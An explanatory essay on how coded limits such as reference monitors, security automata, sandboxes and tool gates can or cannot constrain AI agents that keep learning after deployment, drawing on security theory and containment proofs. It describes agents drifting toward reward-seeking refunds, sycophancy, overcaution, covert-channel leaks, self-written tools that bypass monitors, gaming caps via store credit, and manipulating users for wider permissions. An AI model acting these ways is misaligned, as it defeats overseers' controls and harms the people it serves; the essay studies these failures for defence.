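# Can software and hardware limits constrain an AI system that keeps learning after deployment?

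## Coded limits, trained restraint and systems that go on learning

An AI agent is a program in which a learned model chooses actions, such as sending a payment or editing a file, and other software carries them out. Developers restrain agents by training the model to avoid harmful actions and by surrounding it with software or hardware that blocks certain actions whatever the model chooses. The difference matters most when the agent keeps learning from its work, because new learning can undo earlier training.

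A shop might put an AI agent in charge of customer service, where it reads messages, looks up orders and can issue refunds. Payment software between the agent and the bank rejects any refund above 500 dollars. This is a coded limit, a restriction that software or hardware outside the learned part of the system enforces, whatever that part has learned. Training has also made the agent less likely to give refunds without cause, so it asks what went wrong with the order before it pays. This is a trained restraint, a tendency to hold back that exists only because of training.

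Suppose a customer asks for a 600-dollar refund. If the model agrees and sends the request to the payment software, the software rejects it because it exceeds the 500-dollar limit, regardless of how the model arrived at that amount. If the customer instead asks for 40 dollars back on a parcel that arrived intact, the software would allow the refund, so only the model's trained restraint can prevent it.

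*LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example of such a check. An agent tried to send a refund to a customer's Mastercard, although the customer had paid for the order with a gift card. A general check passed the request because the Mastercard was a valid card on the customer's profile, but the software also had a rule specific to refunds, which caught the error. The software dropped the request before it took effect and returned the reason. The agent explained the rule, the customer accepted a refund to the gift card, and the second request went through.

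A line in the agent's written instructions that forbids refunds above 500 dollars would not be a coded limit. The model usually complies, but only because it was trained to. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that such guidance works only through the model and that later text can override it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise holds that prompts alone do not reliably enforce customer-service rules for airlines and shops, so it adds a check at run time.

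Learning after deployment means any lasting change in behaviour caused by experience in use. Suppose the shop asks customers to rate each conversation, and the agent learns from the ratings. Customers who get their money back will probably give high ratings whether or not they had a good claim, so the ratings reward the unjustified refunds that the agent's trained restraint discourages. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a service agent of this kind in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. After receiving a high rating for an unreasonable refund, the agent came to associate refunds with high ratings.

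The 500-dollar limit does not change, because ratings never reach the payment software. A request for 600 dollars still fails after a year of five-star conversations. But a request for 480 dollars succeeds whether or not it is justified, and the agent may now make many such requests.

Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the rewards the model learned from. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 2 May, the company said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. The case does not isolate the effect of ratings, because this was an early assessment and the votes were one change among several. It does show a developer losing a trained restraint it had wanted to keep.

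### Four places where a deployed system can change

Shao and colleagues sort the possible changes into four routes: weights, memory, tools and workflow. Weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and retraining the shop's model on well-rated conversations would change them. Memory is the store of notes and past cases that the agent consults, and a new note that customers like an early offer of a refund would change it. Tools are the programs the agent can call, and it might write itself a new one that issues refunds in batches. The workflow is the sequence of steps the agent follows to do a job, and it would change if the agent stopped looking up the order.

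They write the update as

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

where θ stands for the four components before a task and θ' for the same components afterwards. The trajectory τ is the record of the task, a chain of situations and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ). The feedback r is the customer's rating in this case, though it can also come from the agent's own verdict on its work. The function f is whatever procedure turns these into a change. An agent's policy, its mapping from situations to actions, depends on θ as a whole, which is why a change in any one component can change behaviour.

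The procedure runs again after every task, so that θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). Designers look for an f that maximizes the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where the utility u typically measures performance. Restraint counts toward that sum only if somebody includes it in u.

The 500-dollar check is not one of the four components. When the agent proposes a refund, the bank receives the request only if the amount is at most 500 dollars. Since θ does not occur in that rule, no update of θ can alter it. This argument assumes that the check lies outside θ. If the shop had put the check inside the refund tool and the agent could rewrite its tools, f could change the limit. Pirch and colleagues studied a class of such agents, named after the open-source program OpenClaw, that can install new skills from a marketplace or modify their own code.

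Most deployed language models have frozen weights until the developer retrains them and releases a new version. Between releases, the system changes mainly through memory and tools. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, puts the usual gap between releases at a few months. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the freezing of weights to the cost and complexity of constant retraining. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, add that new training can erase old abilities and that every update needs a new safety evaluation.

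An AI system's behaviour can change a lot even when its weights are frozen. Tablan and colleagues gave an agent 97 banking tasks, four attempts at each, and a memory that started empty. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, then wrote itself a short rule that it could look up later. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory, and 2.6 times as often when it also saw the correct solution after a failure. Rules that one model wrote also helped a different model.

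The company that makes the memory system ran this test, which measured task success but not restraint. A shared store can spread bad rules as well as useful ones, so a lesson about refunds that one agent picks up could reach every agent that uses the store. The system filters out malicious entries, but it may not catch one like "Refunds please customers", which isn't malicious. And if changing weights requires a fresh safety evaluation, as Tablan and colleagues say, updating memory may take less work partly because nobody repeats that evaluation.

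The code editor Cursor is an exception to the rule about weights. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and Jain reports that the company needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. In a simplified form of the reward, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to show nothing below that point. This trained restraint comes from the reward values, and changing them could move the threshold.

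GitHub Copilot, a rival product, once pursued the same goal with a filter outside the main model. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, a separate small model scored each opportunity to make a suggestion, and the software showed nothing when the score fell below 15 per cent. Only the cut-off was coded, because the score came from a trained model, but retraining the main model would not have changed the cut-off.

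Cursor later applied frequent retraining to Composer, its model for larger coding jobs, producing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. It made fewer and fewer edits until staff, who were monitoring the rate, changed the reward. The designers had not planned this drift towards too much caution, which was the opposite of the refund agent's drift.

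### Reference monitors and least privilege

Computer security has long faced the problem of putting a check outside the thing it checks. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but some users might write programs to reach data they weren't allowed to see. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every relevant action before it takes effect, can block it, and cannot be altered by the programs it monitors. It compares each attempt to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do.

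Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this.

1. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subject can edit protects nothing.
2. The system must invoke it every time. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

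The Honeywell 635, a commercial machine of the day, failed on these points. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always apply. The operating system could not serve as the reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyze completely.

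The refund limit works only if it meets the same conditions. The agent must be unable to change the payment software or the figure of 500. Every refund must pass through the check, including refunds made with any second payment tool that somebody connects later. The check must also be small enough to verify, and anyone can verify a comparison of two numbers. A check that used a second language model to judge whether a refund seemed fair would fail this last condition, however well it performed on average.

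Anderson had malicious programmers in mind. An agent that has learned from ratings may not be malicious, but the design works the same way because the monitor checks the request, not the motive. Pirch and colleagues apply the scheme directly to agents. The language model replaces the untrusted user, and the runtime, the program that executes the model's requests, replaces the operating system's core. Anderson also noted that the scheme assumes that the system knows who its users are, that its premises and communications are secure, and that the hardware works.

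A monitor enforces whatever list it holds, so somebody has to decide what goes on the list. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which engineers still follow. It gives every program and every user only the privileges that the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) presented the same page to computer security students four decades later. The refund agent, for example, needs permission to read orders and return money, but not to change prices or open staff records.

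Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to refuse any access that has not been specifically permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps for years. The case is stronger for an agent that learns, because a list of forbidden tools cannot include one that the agent has not yet written. An allowlist, which names the permitted actions or destinations and refuses all others, already excludes that tool.

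Builders of agents put these ideas into practice with permissions and sandboxes, and with interlocks for machinery. A permission explicitly allows a system to take a given kind of action or reach a given resource. For example, it may let the system read a file but not write to it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish permissions from affordances, which are the resources and opportunities a system has to affect the world. The refund tool is an affordance, and the authority to use it for up to 500 dollars is a permission. They focus on these external factors because current understanding of AI systems' own capabilities and propensities is limited.

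A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts which files, networks and devices a program can reach. The refund agent could run inside a sandbox a script it had written, but the script could not reach the payroll database. Some projects, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, run an existing agent inside a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues explain that projects do this because retrofitting security into the agent itself is difficult and error-prone.

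An interlock is a physical or electronic device, such as the door switch on a microwave oven, that makes a dangerous action impossible unless a set condition is met. The refund agent doesn't need an interlock, but if the shop's software also ran a robot arm in the warehouse, a switch on the safety gate could cut power to the arm's motor whenever the gate was open, regardless of what the software had learned.

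### Three questions about reliability

People who call a limit reliable may mean any of three things, and a limit can do well on one and badly on another.

In the shop example, the limit holds as written if no refund above 500 dollars ever goes out. The rule is exact enough to check against the record of payments, and the theory of enforceable rules covers which requirements a monitor can guarantee in this way. Anderson's conditions also apply, because a hidden second route to the bank would let larger refunds through even if the comparison were correct.

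The shop's limit does not fully cover the harm that matters, which is losing money on baseless claims. It forbids only single refunds above 500 dollars, so the agent can still grant baseless refunds of 500 dollars or less, and learning from ratings pushes it to do so. Similarly, in the Mastercard case in *LedgerAgent*, the general check worked as written but alone would have let the wrong refund through.

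A coded limit works only while people keep it in place. A manager who is tired of complaints can raise the limit to 2,000 dollars in a minute, and even a perfect monitor will then enforce the new figure. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. An agent that learns from people's reactions might gain those permissions without planning to manipulate anyone, by repeating the kinds of request for wider authority that people have approved before.

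## What a monitor can be proved to enforce

For some limits, computer scientists can prove that the limit holds as written, whatever the program behind it does. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules allow such a proof when the monitor can only watch a program's actions one at a time and halt the program if its next action would break the rule. Firewalls, reference monitors and most protections in operating systems and hardware work this way. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements that something bad never happens. Any breach of a safety property shows up at a definite point in the record of actions. The shop's 500-dollar limit is a safety property because the breach would occur when a refund over 500 dollars went out.

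### Traces, prefixes and Schneider's argument

A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of a program, such as "read the order, ask a question, refund 40 dollars". It is infinite if the program never stops. A prefix is the part of a trace up to some point. The letter x stands for a trace, x[..i] for its first i actions, and xy for the trace that starts with x and continues with y. R(x) means x obeys the rule.

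The argument has three steps, and each rests on something that the monitor cannot do.

1. The monitor sees only the run in front of it, not the runs that might have happened instead. It has to judge each trace by itself, so a program obeys the rule exactly when R(x) is true of every trace x that the program can produce.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. Suppose a prefix breaks the rule but a later action would put things right. The program might stop before it got that far, so the monitor cannot let the prefix through. An enforceable rule must therefore treat the damage as permanent: if R(x) is false for a finite trace x, then R(xy) is false for every y.
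3. The monitor cannot wait for ever. It has to reject a bad trace after finitely many actions, so if R(x) is false, R(x[..i]) is already false for some i.

It follows that every forbidden trace has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair:

if R(x) is false, there is an i such that R(x[..i]y) is false for every y.

This is the formal definition of a safety property. A monitor of this kind cannot enforce a rule that does not meet it.

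Schneider concluded that several monitors in a row enforce all their rules at once, so an engineer can build a complicated limit out of simple ones. A monitor with a stricter rule also enforces any looser version of it, as a 400-dollar limit enforces a 500-dollar limit. A monitor that blocked everything would enforce the 500-dollar limit too, but it would make the program useless.

### A monitor with two states

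Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a list of the actions it accepts in each state and the state each action leads to. Before the program takes an action, the monitor checks the list and halts the program if there is no entry for that action in the current state.

His first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Suppose the shop applies this rule to a confidential file of customers' card details. The automaton needs only two states.

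| State | Agent reads the confidential file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| File not yet read | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Halt the agent | Allow |

If the agent sends a greeting, reads the file, looks up an order and then tries to send a reply, the monitor allows the greeting but blocks the reply. A fixed list of permissions could not express this rule, because sending a message is allowed before the agent reads the file and forbidden afterwards. The monitor therefore has to record whether the agent has read the file. To guarantee that the rule holds, it also blocks harmless messages, such as one that gives a delivery date and no card details.

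As with Anderson's reference monitor, the guarantee fails if the program can alter or bypass the monitor. The monitor must also be able to stop the program and have enough memory for the records it needs to keep. Some safety properties require a record that grows without bound, but Schneider saw no sign that rules of practical interest require one.

### Rules that no halting monitor can enforce

A requirement that something good must eventually happen, such as "the task is eventually completed", is a liveness property, not a safety property. No finite record of the agent's actions can show that it has broken such a rule, because it might still finish the task later. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

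A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, though not always a useful one. If the agent must answer a customer within 50 steps, a monitor can prevent a breach by halting the agent before step 51, but then the customer never gets an answer.

The requirement "what is sent does not depend on the secret" fails for a different reason. Suppose the shop keeps a private list of customers it suspects of fraud, and the agent opens each conversation with one of two harmless greetings, "Hello" or "Good morning". To find out whether the choice depends on the list, an observer would have to compare what the agent says to a customer on the list with what it would have said had the customer not been on it. A single trace contains only one of these. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives that name to requirements on whole sets of traces. A limit on the average response time over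 all runs is another example, since a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that, for some hyperproperties, no monitor can reach a verdict from any finite observation.

This matters for learning because a system can lose secrecy without doing anything new. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If the program is then restricted to always output the secret bit, every trace it can produce is still a trace of the original. It therefore satisfies every safety property that the original did, but anyone who reads the output learns the secret.

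Learning often narrows behaviour in this way. The shop's agent might at first choose its greeting at random, then learn from ratings to say "Good morning" only to customers on the fraud list. Any monitor that accepted its greetings before would still accept each one.

A monitor can protect a secret only by enforcing a stricter rule that it can check. The confidential-file rule does this by blocking the whole message, so no card details can leave in it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language model agents. It finds that a monitor that blocks every disclosure after the agent has read unauthorized material is sound, but also rejects runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

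### Covert channels

A program that is banned from sending messages may still leak a secret. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that the program reports nothing to its owner. Some leaks go through storage that both the program and its owner can reach. Others use a legitimate output such as the bill, whose amount might encode a little of the data. Lampson used the term covert channels for routes that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program affects how busy a computer is, and another program on the same machine can detect this. The two-state automaton would miss such a leak, because using the processor does not count as sending a message.

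Lampson thought a designer could list the channels and block them one by one, but that there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a moderately complex system. Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient but impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and that the operating system enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage but limit it. A restricted format for bills, for instance, could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

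He also assumed that a confined program keeps nothing between calls, since otherwise it could collect data and hand it over later. An agent that learns after deployment breaks this condition by definition. Suppose it reads the card file on Monday, writes a note to its own memory and serves another customer on Tuesday. If the monitor resets to "file not yet read" at the start of each conversation, the agent can send the note's contents in a message that the monitor allows. The monitor's record has to last as long as the agent's memory, or the shop has to erase the memory.

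### Monitors that hold actions back, and actions they cannot stop

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) examines which additional rules a monitor can enforce if it can also suppress the program's actions or insert new ones. The paper requires the monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the rule. Under these requirements, a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce exactly the safety properties that permit the program to do nothing and for which a computer can decide whether a finite trace complies.

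The stronger monitor, called an edit automaton, can hold actions back while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole sequence complies. For example, a rule might require any run that does anything to eventually carry out an audit. This is not a safety property, because a run that has not yet carried out an audit could still do so later. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding back every action until the audit happens, so if it never happens, no action takes effect.

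The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes satisfy it, so the automaton keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it has held back. All safety properties are renewal properties. The rule "every resource that the program opens, it eventually closes" is not one when there are several resources, because the program might always open the next resource before it closes the previous one. Every resource would eventually be closed, but after the start at least one would always be open.

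Edit automata need actions that can be delayed. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, let the program receive the reply, and then block the email. *Kairos* (2026) applies the same idea to language model agents with a monitor that can hold an action's effects as long as it decides before they become irreversible.

Some actions a monitor can see but not prevent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), built this distinction into the theory, with the ticking of a clock as the standard example. They compared two rules:

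- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three units of time. The monitor can prevent neither the failure nor the passing of time, but it can refuse the next login, so it can enforce the rule.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time. A breach comes with a tick of the clock, which the monitor cannot stop, so it cannot enforce the rule.

Both rules are safety properties, so being a safety property is not enough to make a rule enforceable. Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, every forbidden trace must have a prefix that ends in an action the monitor can prevent and that no continuation can make permitted. Second, a computer must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a permitted one. Third, the empty trace must be permitted, so that the system complies before it acts.

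The distinction affects how engineers should write rules for machinery. "The robot arm never moves while the gate is open" is unenforceable if a worker can open the gate while the arm is in motion, because the worker's action causes the breach. A lock that keeps the gate shut until the arm has stopped solves the problem by preventing that action. Basin and colleagues also count assigning permissions among the actions that most monitors can only observe. For example, when a manager raises the refund limit, the shop's payment software can observe the change but not prevent it.

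### Agents that use tools

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the theory to language model agents that send emails, move money and edit files. A gate between the agent and its tools can allow, block or replace each action the agent proposes. Nobody can undo an action once it has gone through. Ray's example is an assistant with three rules. It must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, transfer more than a capped total to any one recipient in a day, or send anything after the user withdraws access.

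Ray's first theorem covers gates that never misread a fact the rule depends on. Such a gate can enforce a rule, soundly and transparently, if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate has the right kind of memory to recognise permitted prefixes. The memory in Ray's model holds a limited number of stored values and a counter for each item, such as a recipient. That is enough to enforce the daily cap. A cap of 1,000 dollars per customer per day would stop a run of 480-dollar refunds at the third, although each refund is within the shop's 500-dollar limit.

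A transparent gate, which must let every permitted trace through, can enforce only safety properties. If a rule is not a safety property, it forbids some endless trace whose every finite prefix also begins a permitted trace. The gate must allow each action in that trace, because blocking any of them could block a permitted trace, so it ends up allowing the whole forbidden trace. This limit still holds if the gate can substitute actions or decide at random.

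Irreversibility makes the gate weaker than an edit automaton. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but the gate must allow or block the payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, while blocking the payment may interrupt a run that would have complied.

To enforce the rule about personal data, the gate has to rely on a judge, usually another model, that makes mistakes, because no simple comparison can detect such data in an email. For such gates, Ray offers a statistical certificate instead of a guarantee. If a job takes H actions and the developer wants at most a fraction δ of jobs to go wrong, it is enough to set the judge's threshold so that it misses at most δ/H of violations. With 20 actions per job and a target of at most one bad job in 100, the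 judge may miss at most one violation in 2,000. If somebody can raise the judge's miss rate by up to η by manipulating its input, the bound on the fraction of bad jobs rises from δ to δ + Hη.

The certificate also holds only if the violations used to set the threshold resemble those the agent will propose in use. Ray states this condition, and an agent that learns after deployment is likely to break it, because new ways of working bring new kinds of mistakes. The exact guarantee for the daily cap has no such condition.

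Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. With a target of 5 per cent missed violations, the procedure set every judge's threshold so low that the judge blocked everything. This is probably due more to the small sample than to the quality of the judges. The procedure adds one hypothetical miss to the data as a precaution, and with only about 17 violations in each half of the data, that miss alone exceeds the 5 per cent target.

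Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one gives up and the other may try a new violation, so the second needs more intervention to stay safe. Nobody could detect this difference from records of the systems running without a gate. In a trial of 949 runs per condition, one gate cut successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

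### What learning can and cannot change

None of the exact proofs depends on how the program chooses its actions. Schneider treats a program as the set of traces it can produce, so a retrained agent is a program with a different set. Ray's first theorem holds for every stream of proposals, including those in which the agent reacts to earlier blocks. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also proves, without assuming anything about how the agent picks its requests, that its protected system stays isolated. So while a proof's assumptions hold, no change to the agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow can weaken the guarantee, and the shop doesn't have to retest the 500-dollar limit after each update. Evidence about trained restraint doesn't extend to updated agents in this way, because it comes from tests of a particular version.

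Even when the guarantee holds, if an agent learns to propose more forbidden actions, the monitor will block more of them, and the agent may finish less of its work.

Continued learning can also undermine the assumption that every relevant action passes through the monitor. Schneider warned that the two-state automaton stops messages from leaving only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An engineer can search a fixed program for these once, but an agent that writes its own tools may add another later, and a monitor that recognises messages by the name of the email tool would miss it. A monitor on the network connection would detect it, provided that every tool has to use that connection and that the monitor refuses any traffic not on its allowlist.

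Finally, an agent can learn to cause harm in a way that the rules don't cover. Writing realistic rules is hard even for an agent that doesn't change. *Tether* (2026) needed 24 rules for its tests, plus many allowlists and exemptions, and calls the work tedious and error-prone. To catch mistakes, it tries to prove automatically that the rules never let the system reach a given bad state, but somebody has to specify that state first. In the shop, the bad state might be "a customer has received more than 1,000 dollars in refunds today". If the agent can also issue store credit, and learns that customers rate credit as highly as cash, it can give away as much as before while the proof about refunds remains correct.

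## Arguments that no fixed limit is enough

According to one argument, no single check can block everything harmful, because no program can work out for every other program whether it will do harm. According to a separate argument, even if a monitor perfectly enforces a list of rules that each block one thing, a learner can still pursue its objective by any harmful route the rules leave open.

### The containment theorem

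The argument about checking comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016). *Superintelligence cannot be contained* examines whether a program could contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. The container takes a program R and its input D, which describes the state of the world. It predicts whether running R on D would harm people, and lets R run if and only if it would not.

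The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. If one existed, somebody could write a program that used the procedure to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite.

The proof has five steps.

1. Suppose there is a procedure Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D harms people.
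2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. Running T in isolation harms nobody, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I.
4. It follows that Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T stops on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

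The same proof works if the harmful act is a 600-dollar refund. No procedure can determine, for every tool the shop's agent might write, whether the tool would ever request more than 500 dollars. More generally, by Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies only to what a program does, so it is still possible to check features of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

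Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program on any input and that at least one of its operations harms people. They conclude that containment is incomputable. The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), qualifies this conclusion more carefully, noting that people can still predict whether some programs will halt and that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

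### Particular programs and cautious gatekeepers

A shop doesn't need a procedure that can verify every program, because it runs only a few. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge notes in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary subroutines, since engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't. Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that they can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

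This reply is weaker for an agent that writes its own tools, because each tool is a new program that nobody has examined. Even a short, readable tool can be impossible to certify as safe. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Suppose a tool tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and requests a 600-dollar refund if it finds an exception. There is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but proving that the tool will never make the request would require proving the conjecture.

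The shop's payment software does not need that proof, because it checks the amount only when a request arrives. The containment theorem therefore does not weaken the guarantees for reference monitors. The theorem would apply to a monitor that had to determine whether each action would eventually hurt somebody. That question is undecidable for sufficiently expressive systems, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites this as a reason why monitoring cannot guarantee alignment in general.

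Sometimes a gatekeeper does have to decide from the code alone. It can then reject whatever it cannot clear, which Alfonseca and colleagues' container may not do, because they require it to allow every harmless program. Pérez-Acle replaces that requirement with a weaker one:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

P is the set of safe programs, A is the set the gatekeeper admits, and O is the set it must admit. If O is small enough, a simple list may suffice. One such gatekeeper, the eBPF verifier, screens extensions to an operating system's core. It admits only the extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

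The loss of usefulness depends on the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a simple kind with three, four and five internal states. A crude rule rejected any machine containing the forbidden operation, even if the machine could never reach it. This rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. More careful methods did better on 483,641 very short programs, settling 98.2 per cent of the safety cases with no mistakes.

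Any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe program. For any such gatekeeper, Pérez-Acle constructs a program of about the same length. This program searches for the gatekeeper's approval of it and breaks the rule if it finds that approval. If the gatekeeper approved the program, the program would break the rule, so the gatekeeper never approves it. The program therefore never breaks the rule and is safe.

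Programs like this seem to be rare unless somebody designs them. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps exposed every unsafe program whose status Pérez-Acle could establish. But an agent's tools are not random. If the agent keeps only the tools that pass a check, it may end up with tools whose faults the check tends to miss.

A time limit makes the question decidable. If every tool must stop within T steps, the gatekeeper can run it for T steps and observe what it does. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must do roughly that much computation on some programs. So in the worst case, a perfect check in advance saves little computation compared with running the tool in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation if the tool attempts it.

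### Systems built from proven parts

Engineers can also avoid the problem by building only systems they know how to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that if every component has a property, and every way of combining components preserves it, the finished system has it too. Their example is a neural network that passes data through a fixed series of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the network always finishes, even if an engineer adds another layer.

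That shows only that the network stops. To control its outputs, Melo and colleagues add a filter with a judge function J(i, o), which returns true if output o is acceptable for input i. The filter passes on acceptable outputs and replaces any others with a default that J accepts. If the network and J always finish, every output that leaves the system satisfies J, however the network was trained. The payment check is a filter of this kind, with "no refund" as the default.

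The guarantee can fail when an agent calls its model in a loop, perhaps without end, because J evaluates only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to check the whole system, although the check may take far too long and the system may fail it. They say the main difficulty in practice is defining J.

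### Systems that change after a check

A successful check applies only to the version checked. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. The paper represents the modification as a function Φ, which turns a program x into its successor Φ(x). According to its theorem, under certain conditions, no procedure can identify every program x for which x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe.

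The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "this update does not change whether the program is safe". The theorem requires that some programs have the property and others lack it, and the paper's conditions ensure both. A program that never produces output counts as unsafe before and after the update, so it has the property, while at least one safe program becomes unsafe and so lacks it.

These conditions leave out much of what deployed systems do:

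- Φ may depend only on what the program computes. Two copies of the shop's model could give identical answers but have different weights, and the same round of training could then change them in different ways.
- Φ uses no outside data, whereas the refund agent learns from customers' ratings. The theorem therefore does not describe that agent, although unknown ratings hardly make its future easier to predict.
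- A program that does nothing must count as unsafe. But doing nothing never breaks a rule against large refunds, so the theorem as stated does not cover plain prohibitions. This gap is easy to close, because the same proof works if the silent program is safe and stays safe.

The paper also concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe. This does not follow from the theorem, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update leaves it able to answer no input except possibly 0. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program was safe before the update, but any program known to be safe will predictably become unsafe.

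For some other updates, the conclusion is correct. Suppose the new program answers an input only if the old program never outputs 0 on that input or any smaller one. Predicting whether a safe program stays safe after this update would require finding out whether the old program ever outputs 0, and no procedure can do that for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if engineers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, which reduces the system's ability to improve. The shop might let its agent reorder a list of approved replies but not write new tools. It could also stop the agent after each change and check the new version before letting it resume. If the agent keeps working during the check, it runs a version that nobody has cleared.

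Retesting can miss failures too. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs in which version t passes every test from 0 to t but fails test t + 1, so every version is faulty despite its perfect score. The construction shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. The problem applies to trained restraint but not to the 500-dollar check, which the updates do not change.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The proof assumes that each supervisor is as general as the system it supervises and also modifies itself. It does not cover a supervisor with frozen weights and memory, or a program that compares two numbers.

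### Optimisation inside the limit

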